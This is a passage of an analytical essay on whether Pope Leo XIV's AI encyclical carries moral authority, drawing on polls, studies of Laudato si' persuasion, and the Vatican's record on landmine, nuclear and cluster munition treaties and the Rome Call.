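The most persuasive argument for the Vatican's moral authority on AI is that it has no AI product to sell. At the encyclical's launch, Chris Olah of Anthropic argued for outside voices, saying that AI labs, including his own, have incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, according to The Catholic Times' *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation*. He also asked what it would take for families and the world to flourish if AI models become widespread. "These are not questions that a lab can answer," he said, according to Catholic World Report's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI*.

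The Vatican has its own interests, such as members and influence. But unlike most governments with a large stake in AI, it doesn't depend on income from releasing a model before a competitor does, and it has no army that wants one.

The Church also has about 1.4 billion baptised members, roughly one person in six. Its size doesn't make its moral judgements correct, and many Catholics ignore its teaching on matters such as contraception. But its members give the pope an audience and, perhaps more importantly, sources of information. People in parishes and Catholic schools in poor countries see effects of technology that a company in San Francisco could easily miss.

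The Church's social teaching is relevant because some of the questions AI raises are old. In 1891, Leo XIII wrote about what factory owners owed the workers whose lives industry had changed. Olah credited the Church with millennia of reflection on human dignity. Acemoglu wanted Leo XIV to go further on policy, but still found it "refreshing" that he had spoken, because almost nobody else was asking what purpose AI should serve. Catholic institutions can also develop the teaching. The Star's *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI* (2026) reports that the University of Notre Dame received $50 million from the Lilly Endowment, an American foundation, to work on faith-based ethical frameworks for AI.

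The Holy See has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and observer status at the United Nations. It can also bring together people who might not otherwise meet. From 14 to 16 July 2026, 30 Nobel laureates met AI experts and representatives of large technology companies at the papal estate in Castel Gandolfo, according to Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026). The meeting ended with a declaration on international security. But the Holy See has no formal diplomatic relations with China, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants the Vatican to help slow a race between China and the United States.

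### The abuse crisis and slavery

For decades, bishops in many countries moved priests accused of abusing children to new parishes and hid the accusations from parents and the police. People can reasonably ask why anyone should take moral guidance from the institution those bishops ran. The usual answer is that a hypocrite can be right, as a doctor who smokes can be right about lungs. This is true, but it only addresses whether Leo's claims are correct. People rely on moral authority when they can't easily judge a claim for themselves, and then the speaker's record matters.

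The Church's record on abuse is particularly awkward here because Leo asks AI companies for independent oversight, clear accountability and remedies for people who suffer harm. Church leaders long resisted all three in cases of abuse.

The cover-up in Boston seems to have reduced Americans' confidence in religious institutions. In June 2001, 60% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in "the church or organized religion", according to the trend in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). A year later, after The Boston Globe had exposed the cover-up, 45% did. Confidence in the military rose by 13 points over the same year, so the public had not lost confidence in all institutions. The fall is more striking because the question covers all religious bodies. Confidence in organized religion recovered to 53% by 2004 but has since dropped to 33%.

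Leo could use this failure as an argument. The Church was full of people who believed that they were good and that their institution did important work, yet it investigated itself and protected itself. Many people in AI companies believe the same about themselves and their work, and a pope could tell them from experience why that isn't enough. Leo does discuss the Church itself in paragraphs 86 to 89 of the encyclical, but victims of abuse will reasonably care more about whether bishops now accept outside scrutiny than about anything he writes.

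The Church's record on slavery casts doubt on its moral judgement as well as its conduct. In 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to reduce non-Christians to perpetual servitude. Paul III condemned the enslavement of Indigenous Americans in 1537, but Gregory XVI did not condemn the slave trade as a whole until 1839, 32 years after Britain banned it. Leo XIII condemned slavery itself in 1888, the year Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it.

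McGrath's problem of checking moral experts is less severe here because nearly everyone now agrees on the answer. The Church got it wrong for centuries, while Quakers and others with much less learning got it right. The practice was also profitable, and powerful Catholic states wanted it to continue. AI may become a similar case.

In the encyclical, Leo apologises for how late the condemnation came. An apology can't repair a poor record, but it shows that the Church can recognise an error this large, and people should trust an institution that admits mistakes more than one that never does. The Church did better on eugenics. Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930, when many scientists and progressive politicians still supported eugenics. The Church has not been slow on AI either. The Rome Call came more than two years before ChatGPT, and the encyclical three and a half years after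 it.

### What a pope needs to know about AI

Like most heads of state, Leo is not a computer scientist, although he has a degree in mathematics. Heads of state make decisions about AI with the help of advisers, and Leo can consult a commission, several academies and visitors like Stuart Russell. Marcus, who has spent much of his career on AI, thinks Leo is clearer about it than other world leaders are.

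This reply works for only some questions. To say that nobody has the right to risk everyone's life without their consent, Leo only needs to know that serious experts think AI could pose such a risk. But he couldn't say whether a particular model is safe to release without knowledge that he lacks and his advisers may lack too.

Leo has less authority when a moral judgement depends on a disputed fact. Mowshowitz welcomes the encyclical's "form of moral clarity" but thinks Leo deals only with AI's relatively mundane dangers because he misjudges what it can become. If Mowshowitz is right, better moral reasoning won't help, because the mistake is factual. Leo would keep more of his authority if he made his judgements conditional on what the experts find.

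### Speaking to people who are not Catholic

About five in six people do not belong to the Catholic Church, and some of them deny that it has any moral authority on AI. *The Trumpet*, the magazine of a small American Christian denomination, is an extreme example. Its article *The Catholic Church the Moral Guide on AI?* argues that the Church disqualified itself by following tradition and human reasoning instead of the Bible. A secular reader could object for nearly the opposite reason, that the Church relies too much on revelation.

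Mowshowitz's complaint is more typical of the people Tegmark needs to reach. He isn't Catholic and finds much of Leo's worldview "highly alien and highly wrong", but he says this has remarkably little to do with religion. He objects to Leo's economics, which he considers left-wing and too concerned with protecting jobs. He could reject all of that and still accept a warning about machines that nobody can control.

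That suggests a way for Leo to speak to people of different beliefs. A Hindu or an atheist has no reason to accept a conclusion because it follows from the Christian doctrine of creation, but can judge for herself whether a handful of executives should decide everyone's future. Leo can honestly give both kinds of reason to different audiences, as long as he believes both. He would still have to accept being one voice among several, and FLI seems to expect this. In *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, Vish and Khan (2026) describe how the team behind FLI's project on traditional religions and AI invited leaders from several faiths to a gathering in Washington about the encyclical.

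### Independence from companies and campaigners

The Vatican has no product to sell, but that does less for its moral authority if its friends have one. Olah was among the presenters at the encyclical's launch, which Leo attended in person, contrary to custom. In the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope thanked Olah "in a special way" and accepted his invitation "to walk together". Leo's text warns that power in few hands tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. The Star paired this warning with the observation that companies such as Anthropic were on the way to being worth a trillion dollars.

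On the day of the launch, the Pontifical Academy for Life and Deloitte Central Mediterranean held a conference on AI and human dignity, according to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). Deloitte advises companies on adopting AI. Microsoft and IBM were among the first signatories of the academy's Rome Call in 2020. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* also mentions Vatican meetings with Meta, Google and Amazon.

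Paolo Benanti, who has done as much as anyone to build these relationships, has warned about "ethical washing", in which a company uses talk of ethics to look responsible without changing what it does. A photograph with the pope would help a company look responsible, and signing a list of broad principles requires almost nothing of it.

FLI doesn't sell AI, but its involvement creates a similar problem because it wants a ban on superintelligence. It co-hosted the October meeting and funds religious projects on AI. If the Vatican now called for a ban, critics could say with some justification that a pressure group had spent two years asking for one.

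The Vatican can't avoid all this by refusing to meet people, because it needs to learn about AI from those who build it and to influence them. 24 Chasa reports Cardinal Czerny as saying the commission wants to hear from business as well as scientists. A better test of independence is whether the Vatican disagrees with its guests, and Leo has done fairly well on that. He put his name to a paragraph on machine understanding that Olah apparently doubts, and he left out the ban Tegmark had asked for.

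A suspicious reader could answer that an encyclical without a ban suits Anthropic well. If Häggström is right that Claude wrote large parts of it, Anthropic's connection to it goes beyond a seat on a panel. There is no evidence that the company or campaigners dictated the content, but popes don't normally publish who commented on their drafts, so outsiders have little information. The commission could remove much of the doubt by listing its meetings and any money or services it accepts from companies and campaign groups.

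### Whom people trust

Most recent surveys on Leo are American, which is a limitation, although the leading AI companies are also in the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) has the largest sample of all adults, and *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (Smith, 2026) gives Pew's results for Catholics.

| Survey | Sample and date | Favourable to Leo | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US adults | 9,750, 26 May–1 June 2026 | 61% | 18% |
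| Smith, US Catholics | 1,848, 26 May–1 June 2026 | 78% | 12% |
| Verasight, US adults | 2,000, published 3 June 2026 | 48% | 15% |

The two figures for all adults probably differ mainly because Verasight's respondents could more easily express no opinion. Leo is clearly popular beyond his Church. If Catholics are a fifth of American adults, Pew's results imply that about 57% of non-Catholic adults view him favourably.

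In the summer of 2025, 62% of adults viewed Leo favourably, 8% viewed him unfavourably, and 27% had never heard of him. By June 2026 he was better known, but almost all the net change was a rise in unfavourable views. In the meantime, he had criticised the war in Iran and President Trump had attacked him for it. Among Catholics who are Republicans or lean that way, unfavourable views rose from 6% to 22%. Gallup found that 57% of Republicans but only 17% of Democrats have high confidence in organised religion, so the Americans who trust churches most are probably not the ones who like this pope most.

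People also seem to agree with him about AI, but this is evidence of his authority only if he influenced their views. Scanlon's *Poll* reports that in an Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 61% shared his view that AI can do good as long as human dignity is protected, and 83% agreed with his statement that AI has no body, joy or pain. Most of them could have held these views before he wrote about AI.

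None of these surveys asked whether people trust the pope *on AI*, so the best available evidence is about broader groups. Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults on 1–15 June 2026 and found that 33% had high confidence in organised religion, compared with 20% in large technology companies. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 points. For the federal government, the gap was 28 points. The Vatican's main rivals for public trust are therefore not widely trusted.

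Scientists are stronger rivals to the Vatican for public trust on AI. The pollster Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which FLI published. Respondents' trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, though one in five respondents trusted nobody.

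The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys people around the world about AI, found that more people trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests than trusted faith or community leaders to do so. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports a gap of about 12 percentage points, based on survey rounds of about 1,000 people each between March and August 2025. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports the same ranking, with only family doctors and public research institutions above AI.

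The question groups the pope with local preachers and neighbourhood organisers, and people may trust a chatbot that gives good advice about a rash without considering it a moral guide. Still, the result suggests that a religious title doesn't earn much trust by itself. Leo would probably be more convincing on loss of control if he appeared with independent scientists, who could vouch for the facts while he made the moral argument.

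## Whether a pope's words change public opinion

Leo could affect AI by changing what the public believes and demands. If he convinced enough voters that nobody should build a machine people can't stop, politicians would have a reason to act. Trust alone wouldn't achieve this, since people can admire a pope without changing their minds.

The best evidence on whether a pope can change public opinion comes from climate change. On 18 June 2015 Pope Francis released *Laudato si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment. He cited the scientific consensus that people are warming the planet and called preventing the harm a moral duty, above all towards the poor. Several teams of American researchers had surveys ready, and most found that Francis moved opinion a little or not at all. The teams disagree about whether he also drove liberals and conservatives further apart.

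### Before and after *Laudato si'*

The most favourable results come from *The Francis Effect* (2015), a George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication report by Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason and Yale universities. Maibach's team surveyed the same Americans in early spring and again in October, after Francis had visited the United States. According to Commonweal, the sample was 905 people, including 222 Catholics. The changes below are based on figures in the National Catholic Reporter.

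| | All Americans, spring to autumn | Catholics, spring to autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Think global warming is happening | 62% to 66% | 64% to 74% |
| Think it will harm the world's poor | 49% to 61% | 42% to 62% |
| Had heard of the encyclical | 5% to 19% | 8% to 24% |

If Catholics made up about a quarter of the sample, belief in global warming rose by only about 2 points among everyone else. So belief rose much more among Catholics, as one would expect if the pope was responsible. The growth in concern for the poor also fits this explanation, because Francis had stressed it.

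But although belief rose by 10 points among Catholics, only 4% of them said their views on the subject had changed in the past year. People often fail to notice that they have changed their minds, and some of the rise may be chance, since 222 people is a small sample. About a third of Catholics did say that Francis had influenced their views, though most of these said "a little", according to Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little* (2015). The article also reports that 56% had come across his views in the media and only 18% had heard anyone discuss them in church.

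The design also can't separate Francis's effect from that of other events that year. The Obama administration announced limits on power plant emissions in August, and governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference. Maibach and colleagues claimed only that the pope had contributed to the change.

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College surveyed 911 adults in September 2015. Of these, 15% said the encyclical had made them more convinced that global warming is happening and requires action, while 3% said it had made them less convinced. The researchers, writing for Brookings, called this a "slight impact". One of them, Barry Rabe, told the National Catholic Reporter that five to one is an unusually high ratio for a statement by any individual, and that Al Gore had produced very little movement either way. But someone who already agreed with Francis might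 say "more convinced" just to show approval.

### Backlash against the encyclical

Nan Li and colleagues, however, found no broad rise in public concern about climate change after the pope's encyclical, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*. They interviewed 1,381 people by phone in the week before the encyclical's release and 1,374 two weeks after it, with extra Catholics in both samples. They measured concern by combining answers on whether people cause climate change, how serious it is, and whether most scientists agree that it is happening.

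People who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned on average than people who hadn't. But liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics showed the same pattern. The differences were small, but Li said the pope's appeal had "backfired" with conservatives.

The researchers' explanation is clearest for a conservative Catholic whose political friends doubt climate change and whose pope says it is real. If she changed her mind about the climate, she might lose some standing among her friends. Deciding that the pope is wrong about everything would be worse. The easiest option is to decide that he is a fine religious leader who knows little about climate science. Jeb Bush, a Catholic then running for president, did roughly this when he said that he didn't get his economic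 policy from his pope. Psychologists call this identity-protective cognition, meaning that people judge evidence partly by whether accepting it would set them against their own group.

Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical did rate Francis as less credible on climate change than those who hadn't. But media habits offer a simpler explanation for the gap in concern. Someone who listens to conservative talk radio all day is more likely both to doubt climate change and to hear a presenter attack the encyclical. He would then appear in the survey as a sceptic who had heard of the encyclical, even if it had no effect on him. *Even the Pope Has Difficulty Convincing People of Climate Change*, a conference abstract by the same team, links denial to awareness of the encyclical among Fox News viewers in particular, which is consistent with either explanation.

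The researchers could partly test this because they had interviewed 602 people before and after the release. Of these, 175 first heard of the encyclical between the two interviews, and they did not become significantly more polarised about the climate. Most people's views hardly changed. This result is evidence against a large backlash, though 175 people are too few to rule out a small one.

Asheley Landrum and colleagues used the same interviews to look more closely at the pope's credibility. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), they concluded that people accept or reject the message depending on how credible they find Francis, and that liberal views raise his credibility while conservative views lower it. Catholics who knew about the encyclical didn't find him more credible overall than those who didn't.

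The claim that the encyclical polarised opinion about the climate is weak, but there is better evidence that politics affected people's opinion of the pope as a guide to the subject. A later experiment about refugees also suggests that backlash is avoidable. Researchers showed white evangelical Republicans a Christian message in favour of refugees, whom Donald Trump wanted to keep out. The message improved attitudes on some measures, and strong Republicans were no more resistant to it than others.

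### What experiments add

Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues ran an experiment with a national sample of 1,212 American adults. They briefly reminded a randomly chosen group of Pope Francis and compared that group's views on climate change with everyone else's. The reminder made people, especially Republicans, more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. Democrats who were reminded of him felt more personally responsible for causing the problem and for reducing it.

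The two teams measured different things, so the Republican result may not contradict the evidence of a backlash, though it appears to show the opposite. A Republican can agree that climate change raises moral questions and still doubt that people are causing it. Schuldt and colleagues asked about moral beliefs and responsibility, not about a carbon tax or any other policy.

The effects were also stronger among people who already knew more about the pope's views. (About 44% said they knew nothing.) This difference suggests the exposure mainly reminded people of something they had heard before. Such reminders, which psychologists call primes, can change an answer given a minute later without changing anyone's mind for long.

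Some readers react badly to a pope in the news. In *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, Myrick and Comfort gave 415 people a news story about either climate change or poverty, with or without Francis in it. Catholic Democrats were more supportive when he appeared, but political independents responded less favourably. Only about 100 people read each of the four versions, and the researchers then divided those groups by party and religion, so these results need repeating.

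Small experiments often miss small effects. If researchers split 1,212 people evenly into two groups and ask a yes-or-no question, they can reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points. They will usually miss a real effect of 1 or 2 points, and if such an effect does reach statistical significance, they will overestimate it.

Combining many experiments helps. Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, obtained the original data from 43 studies and analysed them all in the same way. They made three comparisons:

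| Comparison | Average effect | Spread between settings (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message or an unrelated one | 1 point | 4 points |
| Religious message against a similar secular one | 1 point | 2 points |
| Policy with a religious leader's endorsement against the same policy without it | 1 point | 3 points |

Each average has a standard error of 1 point, so the true figure could easily be zero or as much as 3 points. Neither religious people nor people who belonged to a religion responded more strongly than others. This counts against the hope that a pope's words carry special weight with a billion Catholics, but it is more encouraging for a pope who wants to reach non-Catholics, who seem about as easy or hard to persuade.

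The effects of endorsements also vary between settings. If they follow a bell curve, an endorsement would move opinion by more than 4 points in about one setting in six, and would move it in the wrong direction in more than a third. Leo's endorsement might have one of the larger effects, since he is far better known than most clergy, but nobody can tell that from the average.

These experiments also typically measure the effect of one message, given once. A pope can repeat a message for years, and bishops, teachers and journalists repeat it too. The effects could add up to more than 1 point, or people could stop listening.

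### Facts and morals

In 2015, Francis made a factual claim, that human activity is warming the planet, and a moral one, that people have a duty to stop it. In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) tried to work out which claim did more to change public opinion. They apparently used the same George Mason and Yale survey as Maibach, and compared Catholics who go to church at least weekly with everyone else.

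The churchgoers' support for action on climate change grew more than other people's. They also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, and the sceptics among them became more certain that it was happening. These last two results just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067 and p = 0.079). The survey seems to have included only 222 Catholics, so the number of sceptics who attend weekly must have been tiny.

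Catholics who became surer of the facts about climate change also became more supportive of action, while those who came to see it as a religious issue changed their views on policy much less. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy conclude that the pope affected policy preferences by changing factual beliefs. That may be too strong, because nobody randomly assigned these changes of belief. Some Catholics may have come to favour action for other reasons and only then grown surer of the science.

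If they are right, though, that is a problem for Tegmark's statement, which takes its prediction from executives and its morals from the Vatican. People may need convincing that AI could escape human control before they care who has the right to build it. Francis could point to a scientific consensus on warming, but Leo has no such consensus on AI. His best-known factual claim about AI is that machines don't understand what they produce. A reader who takes this to mean that AI could never outwit people would worry less about losing control, so the pope would have moved public opinion away from Tegmark's view.

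### How many people heard, and for how long

An encyclical can't persuade people who never hear of it. NORC's *New Survey On Americans’ Views On Papal Encyclical On Climate Change* (2015) reports a summer 2015 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and Yale researchers, in which fewer than one in three Americans and 40% of Catholics knew of Francis's efforts on global warming. Very few thought of warming as a religious issue, although a majority thought it appropriate for the pope to take a position. A later survey listed by the Climate Advocacy Lab found that only a third of US Catholics had heard of *Laudato si'*, and that those who went to Mass were more likely to know the Church's teaching on the environment.

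There is little evidence on how long any effect lasted. YouGov found that opinion shifted about as much after the encyclical as it had that January, when two American government agencies released a report on global temperatures, and the effect of that report soon faded. In the Maibach survey, belief and concern were higher in October, almost four months after the encyclical's release, but Francis had just been in the country and on television. None of these researchers followed the same people for several years, so a lasting "Francis effect" is possible but unproven.

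The evidence also shows little about the rest of the world, because nearly all of it is American. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy did find some sign that European Catholics became more likely to call themselves environmentalists after the encyclical. In a 2014 Pew survey, 73% of Panamanians thought religious leaders should have at least some influence on politics, far more than in the United States. A pope might well persuade more people there, but Panama has no frontier AI companies to regulate.

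The number of papers makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Li and Landrum shared one set of interviews, and Maibach seems to have shared another with Schonfeld and Winter-Levy. Some of the apparent disagreement between the two sets comes from timing. Li's team stopped interviewing two weeks after the release, when the political argument was most intense, while Maibach's team interviewed people again in the autumn.

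### Why AI might be different

Climate change was among the hardest topics a pope could have chosen in the United States, because opinion on it was already split by party. Before the encyclical, 62% of Catholic Democrats but only 24% of Catholic Republicans thought people were warming the planet. PBS's *Can Pope Francis Bridge the Political Divide over Climate Change?* reports that 92% of liberal Democrats saw solid evidence of warming, while 56% of conservative Republicans said there was none. The parties are much closer on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's February poll, large majorities of both Harris and Trump voters preferred the pro-human vision. A conservative Catholic can therefore accept Leo's warning about AI without opposing her friends, and she has less reason to conclude that he doesn't understand the subject.

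This could change quickly if party leaders took opposite sides. Catholics' views of the pope already differ somewhat by party. In PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*, 79% of Catholic Democrats and 67% of Catholic Republicans view Leo favourably. The gap was wider for Francis by 2024, at 89% to 63% (Religion News Service, 2024). If Trump attacked Leo over AI as he has over Iran, many Republicans would face the same choice that conservative Catholics faced in 2015.

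Because the parties agree, Leo also has fewer people to persuade. The Weirton Daily Times (2026) reports that more than half of the 1,005 American adults in an Elon University survey, released eight months before the encyclical, already expected AI to do more harm than good to core human capacities such as empathy and moral judgement. ACS Technologies (2026), which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March and found that many Catholics already agreed with Leo that AI should serve people without replacing them.

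Leo could more plausibly change how much people care, which FLI's poll did not measure. After *Laudato si'*, more Americans said they heard about global warming in the media every week and talked about it. Teresa Myers, Maibach and colleagues later found that Francis's message had prompted people who were already convinced to take certain kinds of political action. So many people are already convinced about AI that prompting them to act might matter more than raising agreement by another few points.

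### What nobody has measured about *Magnifica humanitas*

No pollster seems to have published how many people have heard of Leo's encyclical or whether it changed their views, so the evidence so far is mostly anecdotes. AP's *'Love my woke pope'* (2026) reports that an Instagram account with more than 3 million followers shared Leo's call to "disarm" AI, and quotes a 27-year-old comedian who said Leo was the first world leader in her sphere to make an announcement of this magnitude. Young people who don't go to church evidently noticed the encyclical, which is encouraging for Tegmark, but a joke can spread widely among people who already agreed with it.

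Polls taken just after the encyclical's release measured Leo's popularity, not whether anyone had changed their mind about AI. Scanlon reports a net favourability rating of plus 37 points, but it isn't clear that the encyclical made him more popular. Smith notes that Leo's favourable rating among US Catholics fell from 84% in the summer of 2025 to 78% in the week after the release, though his quarrel with Trump probably explains much of the drop.

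An experiment could still measure whether Leo's words persuade people, and the online research plan *Vignette draft* offers a useful starting point. Participants would read real statements by politicians and religious leaders, including Leo, and the effect would be compared with that of a neutral Wikipedia passage. They would also say how much authority they think each speaker has on the religious and political sides of an issue. However, the plan's four issues don't include AI, and its speakers often say opposite things. On immigration, for example, Leo asks for compassion and Vice President JD Vance warns of harm, so any difference in effect could come from the speaker or from what he said.

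For AI, researchers could test Leo's remark that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one that nobody can adequately control. One group would read it under his name, a second with no name attached, and a third as the view of a computer scientist who shares it. A fourth would read a neutral text about AI. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the pope's name, and comparing the second and fourth would show the effect of the argument alone. The researchers should ask about facts, morals and policy separately. They should also offer people the chance to write to their representative, which takes some effort, and interview everyone again six months later.

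The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* on a yes-or-no question that a share *p* of people would otherwise answer with yes,

people needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d².

About 69% of voters in FLI's poll supported prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Detecting a 3-point rise would take about 3,800 people per group. Detecting the average effect of 1 point that Sarkar and Coppock found would take about 34,000 per group, and a study that large probably won't be funded.

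Even a large experiment of this kind would only show what happens when people read the pope's words, and most people never do. A bishop could help researchers test the effect of sermons instead. Suppose a diocese with 200 parishes planned to preach on *Magnifica humanitas* and drew lots for which 100 would do so in the first month. Researchers could survey parishioners in all 200 before the first sermon and again before the other 100 parishes began. The difference between the two groups would show how hearing about it in church affects Catholics' views. The diocese wouldn't have to add any sermons, since every parish would hear them in the end.

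## Whether moral appeals change treaties, laws and companies

Leo might affect AI without changing many people's minds. Diplomats and officials write most of the rules on dangerous technology, often while the public is paying little attention, and they might act on what he says, as might companies. The Vatican has tried to influence weapons policy in this way several times and has helped bring about bans, but the countries with the most to give up have mostly stayed out of them.

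### How an appeal becomes a rule

A moral appeal has to go through four steps before it restricts anyone. Someone calls a practice wrong, and states or companies support that judgement. They then write an agreement that binds whoever signs it. Finally, someone has to check that the signatories comply and penalize those that don't.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a similar process in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They argued that a new norm tends to spread quickly once about a third of states have accepted it, because the remaining governments start to worry about standing apart. But a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain critical states. Japan's participation matters far more to a whaling ban than Switzerland's, for example. For superintelligence, the United States and China are critical, and a treaty among 150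 other countries wouldn't stop the companies closest to building it.

Since every step has to succeed, the chances multiply:

chance of a working rule = P(naming) × P(gathering) × P(writing) × P(enforcing),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose these are 90%, 60%, 50% and 30%, which gives about an 8% chance overall. (The figures are invented.) A pope who made the naming certain would raise the total to only 9%. If he instead helped raise the chance of gathering enough states from 60% to 80%, the total would be about 11%, and raising enforcement from 30% to 50% would bring it to nearly 14%. Plenty of people have already said that it would be wrong to build AI that nobody can control, so another condemnation probably adds less than help with the later steps.

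### The 1997 landmine ban

Groups outside the Vatican did most of the work on the landmine ban. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban in 1994. John Paul II also appealed in the mid-1990s for an end to the production and use of anti-personnel mines.

Governments first tried to address landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively cruel. Its parties decide by consensus, and in 1996 they could agree only on tighter rules for using mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited every willing state to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could settle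 disputed points, so when the United States asked for exceptions, the others could refuse without ending the talks. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

The treaty now has about 160 parties, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. It has still done a lot of good. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Landmines are cheap weapons that many armies could do without, so most governments found it fairly easy to give them up.

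Since Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they fear a Russian attack. Poland and Lithuania are mostly Catholic, so the Church's support for the ban evidently didn't outweigh that fear.

The Holy See signed the mine ban treaty in Ottawa and was among the first states to ratify it. Catholics who worked with mine victims probably contributed more to it than the pope did. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine and worked with the Jesuit Refugee Service, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in 1997. Canada, Norway and Austria would almost certainly have got their treaty even if John Paul had said nothing.

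### The 2017 nuclear weapons ban

The Vatican was more prominent in the campaign against nuclear weapons. In 1982 John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament. The Holy See circulated a paper questioning this position at a conference in Vienna in December 2014. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The Holy See, Guyana and Thailand ratified it on 20 September, the day it opened for signature. Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons that November, after the ban had been adopted.

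Others also led the push for the nuclear ban treaty. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted the conferences that led to its negotiation, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty. The Holy See's ratification was one of the 50 needed for the treaty to enter into force in January 2021.

About 75 states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They include none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no member of NATO, the military alliance that relies on American nuclear weapons. Among countries with large Catholic populations, Austria and Ireland joined, while Italy, Spain, Portugal and Poland, which belong to NATO, did not. By this rough test of the Vatican's influence, military alliances predict membership much better than religion does.

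The treaty hasn't removed any warheads so far. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as the landmine treaty did with mines, but a government that believes its survival depends on a weapon can tolerate a lot of shame. Governments that come to see advanced AI as essential to their survival would be just as hard to persuade.

The Holy See made its clearest practical contribution to a different treaty, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway led the negotiations, and the Holy See belonged to the core group of seven states that organised them. A core group decides who to invite, what to put in the first draft and when to stop waiting for reluctant states, so the Holy See did more than make speeches. More than 110 states are now parties, though again not the United States, Russia or China.

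### What the Rome Call achieved with companies

The Pontifical Academy for Life sought voluntary commitments from companies through the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft and IBM signed it in February 2020, together with the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, signed in 2024. Signatories accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

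The Rome Call got large companies to talk to the Vatican about AI early on, and later drew in Jewish, Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu leaders. These contacts are useful to an institution that wants to bring rivals together, and the academy could hardly have built them quickly once the race had begun.

The Rome Call has no inspectors, penalties or deadlines, and it doesn't prohibit signatories from building any particular system. Microsoft began pursuing superintelligence in 2025 without having to withdraw its signature. A company can describe almost any product as reliable and inclusive, particularly when it assesses the product itself.

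The nearest thing to a success is in facial recognition, which the Rome Call mentions as a technology in need of regulation. In June 2020, less than four months after signing the Call, IBM announced that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until there was a federal law. But George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer and the protests that followed explain these decisions better, because they also account for Amazon, which hadn't signed the Call but suspended police use of its own software in the same week. All three companies acted shortly after the murder, and IBM's chief executive presented his decision to Congress as part of a response to racial injustice.

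It is also hard to credit the Rome Call with later laws. An expert group appointed by the European Commission had already published rather similar principles in April 2019, and the EU's AI Act grew out of the Commission's own work. Companies can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but the Rome Call has no such penalty.

On the day Leo released his encyclical, Archbishop Pegoraro said that the Rome Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to Rome Call's *Archbishop Pegoraro* (2026). This is a fair judgement of the principles, but it doesn't show whether the signatories have followed them. Benanti seemed to accept this in October, when he remarked that principles had long been agreed but binding rules were missing. Of the four steps, the Rome Call got as far as naming some problems and gathering some companies.

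### What the Vatican asked of the Geneva conference

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, are the nearest test of whether Leo can influence a binding rule. He made a specific request of governments that were due to meet within three weeks. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that he urged the states meeting in Geneva to move towards a ban. He repeated his message on X after the audience on 30 October.

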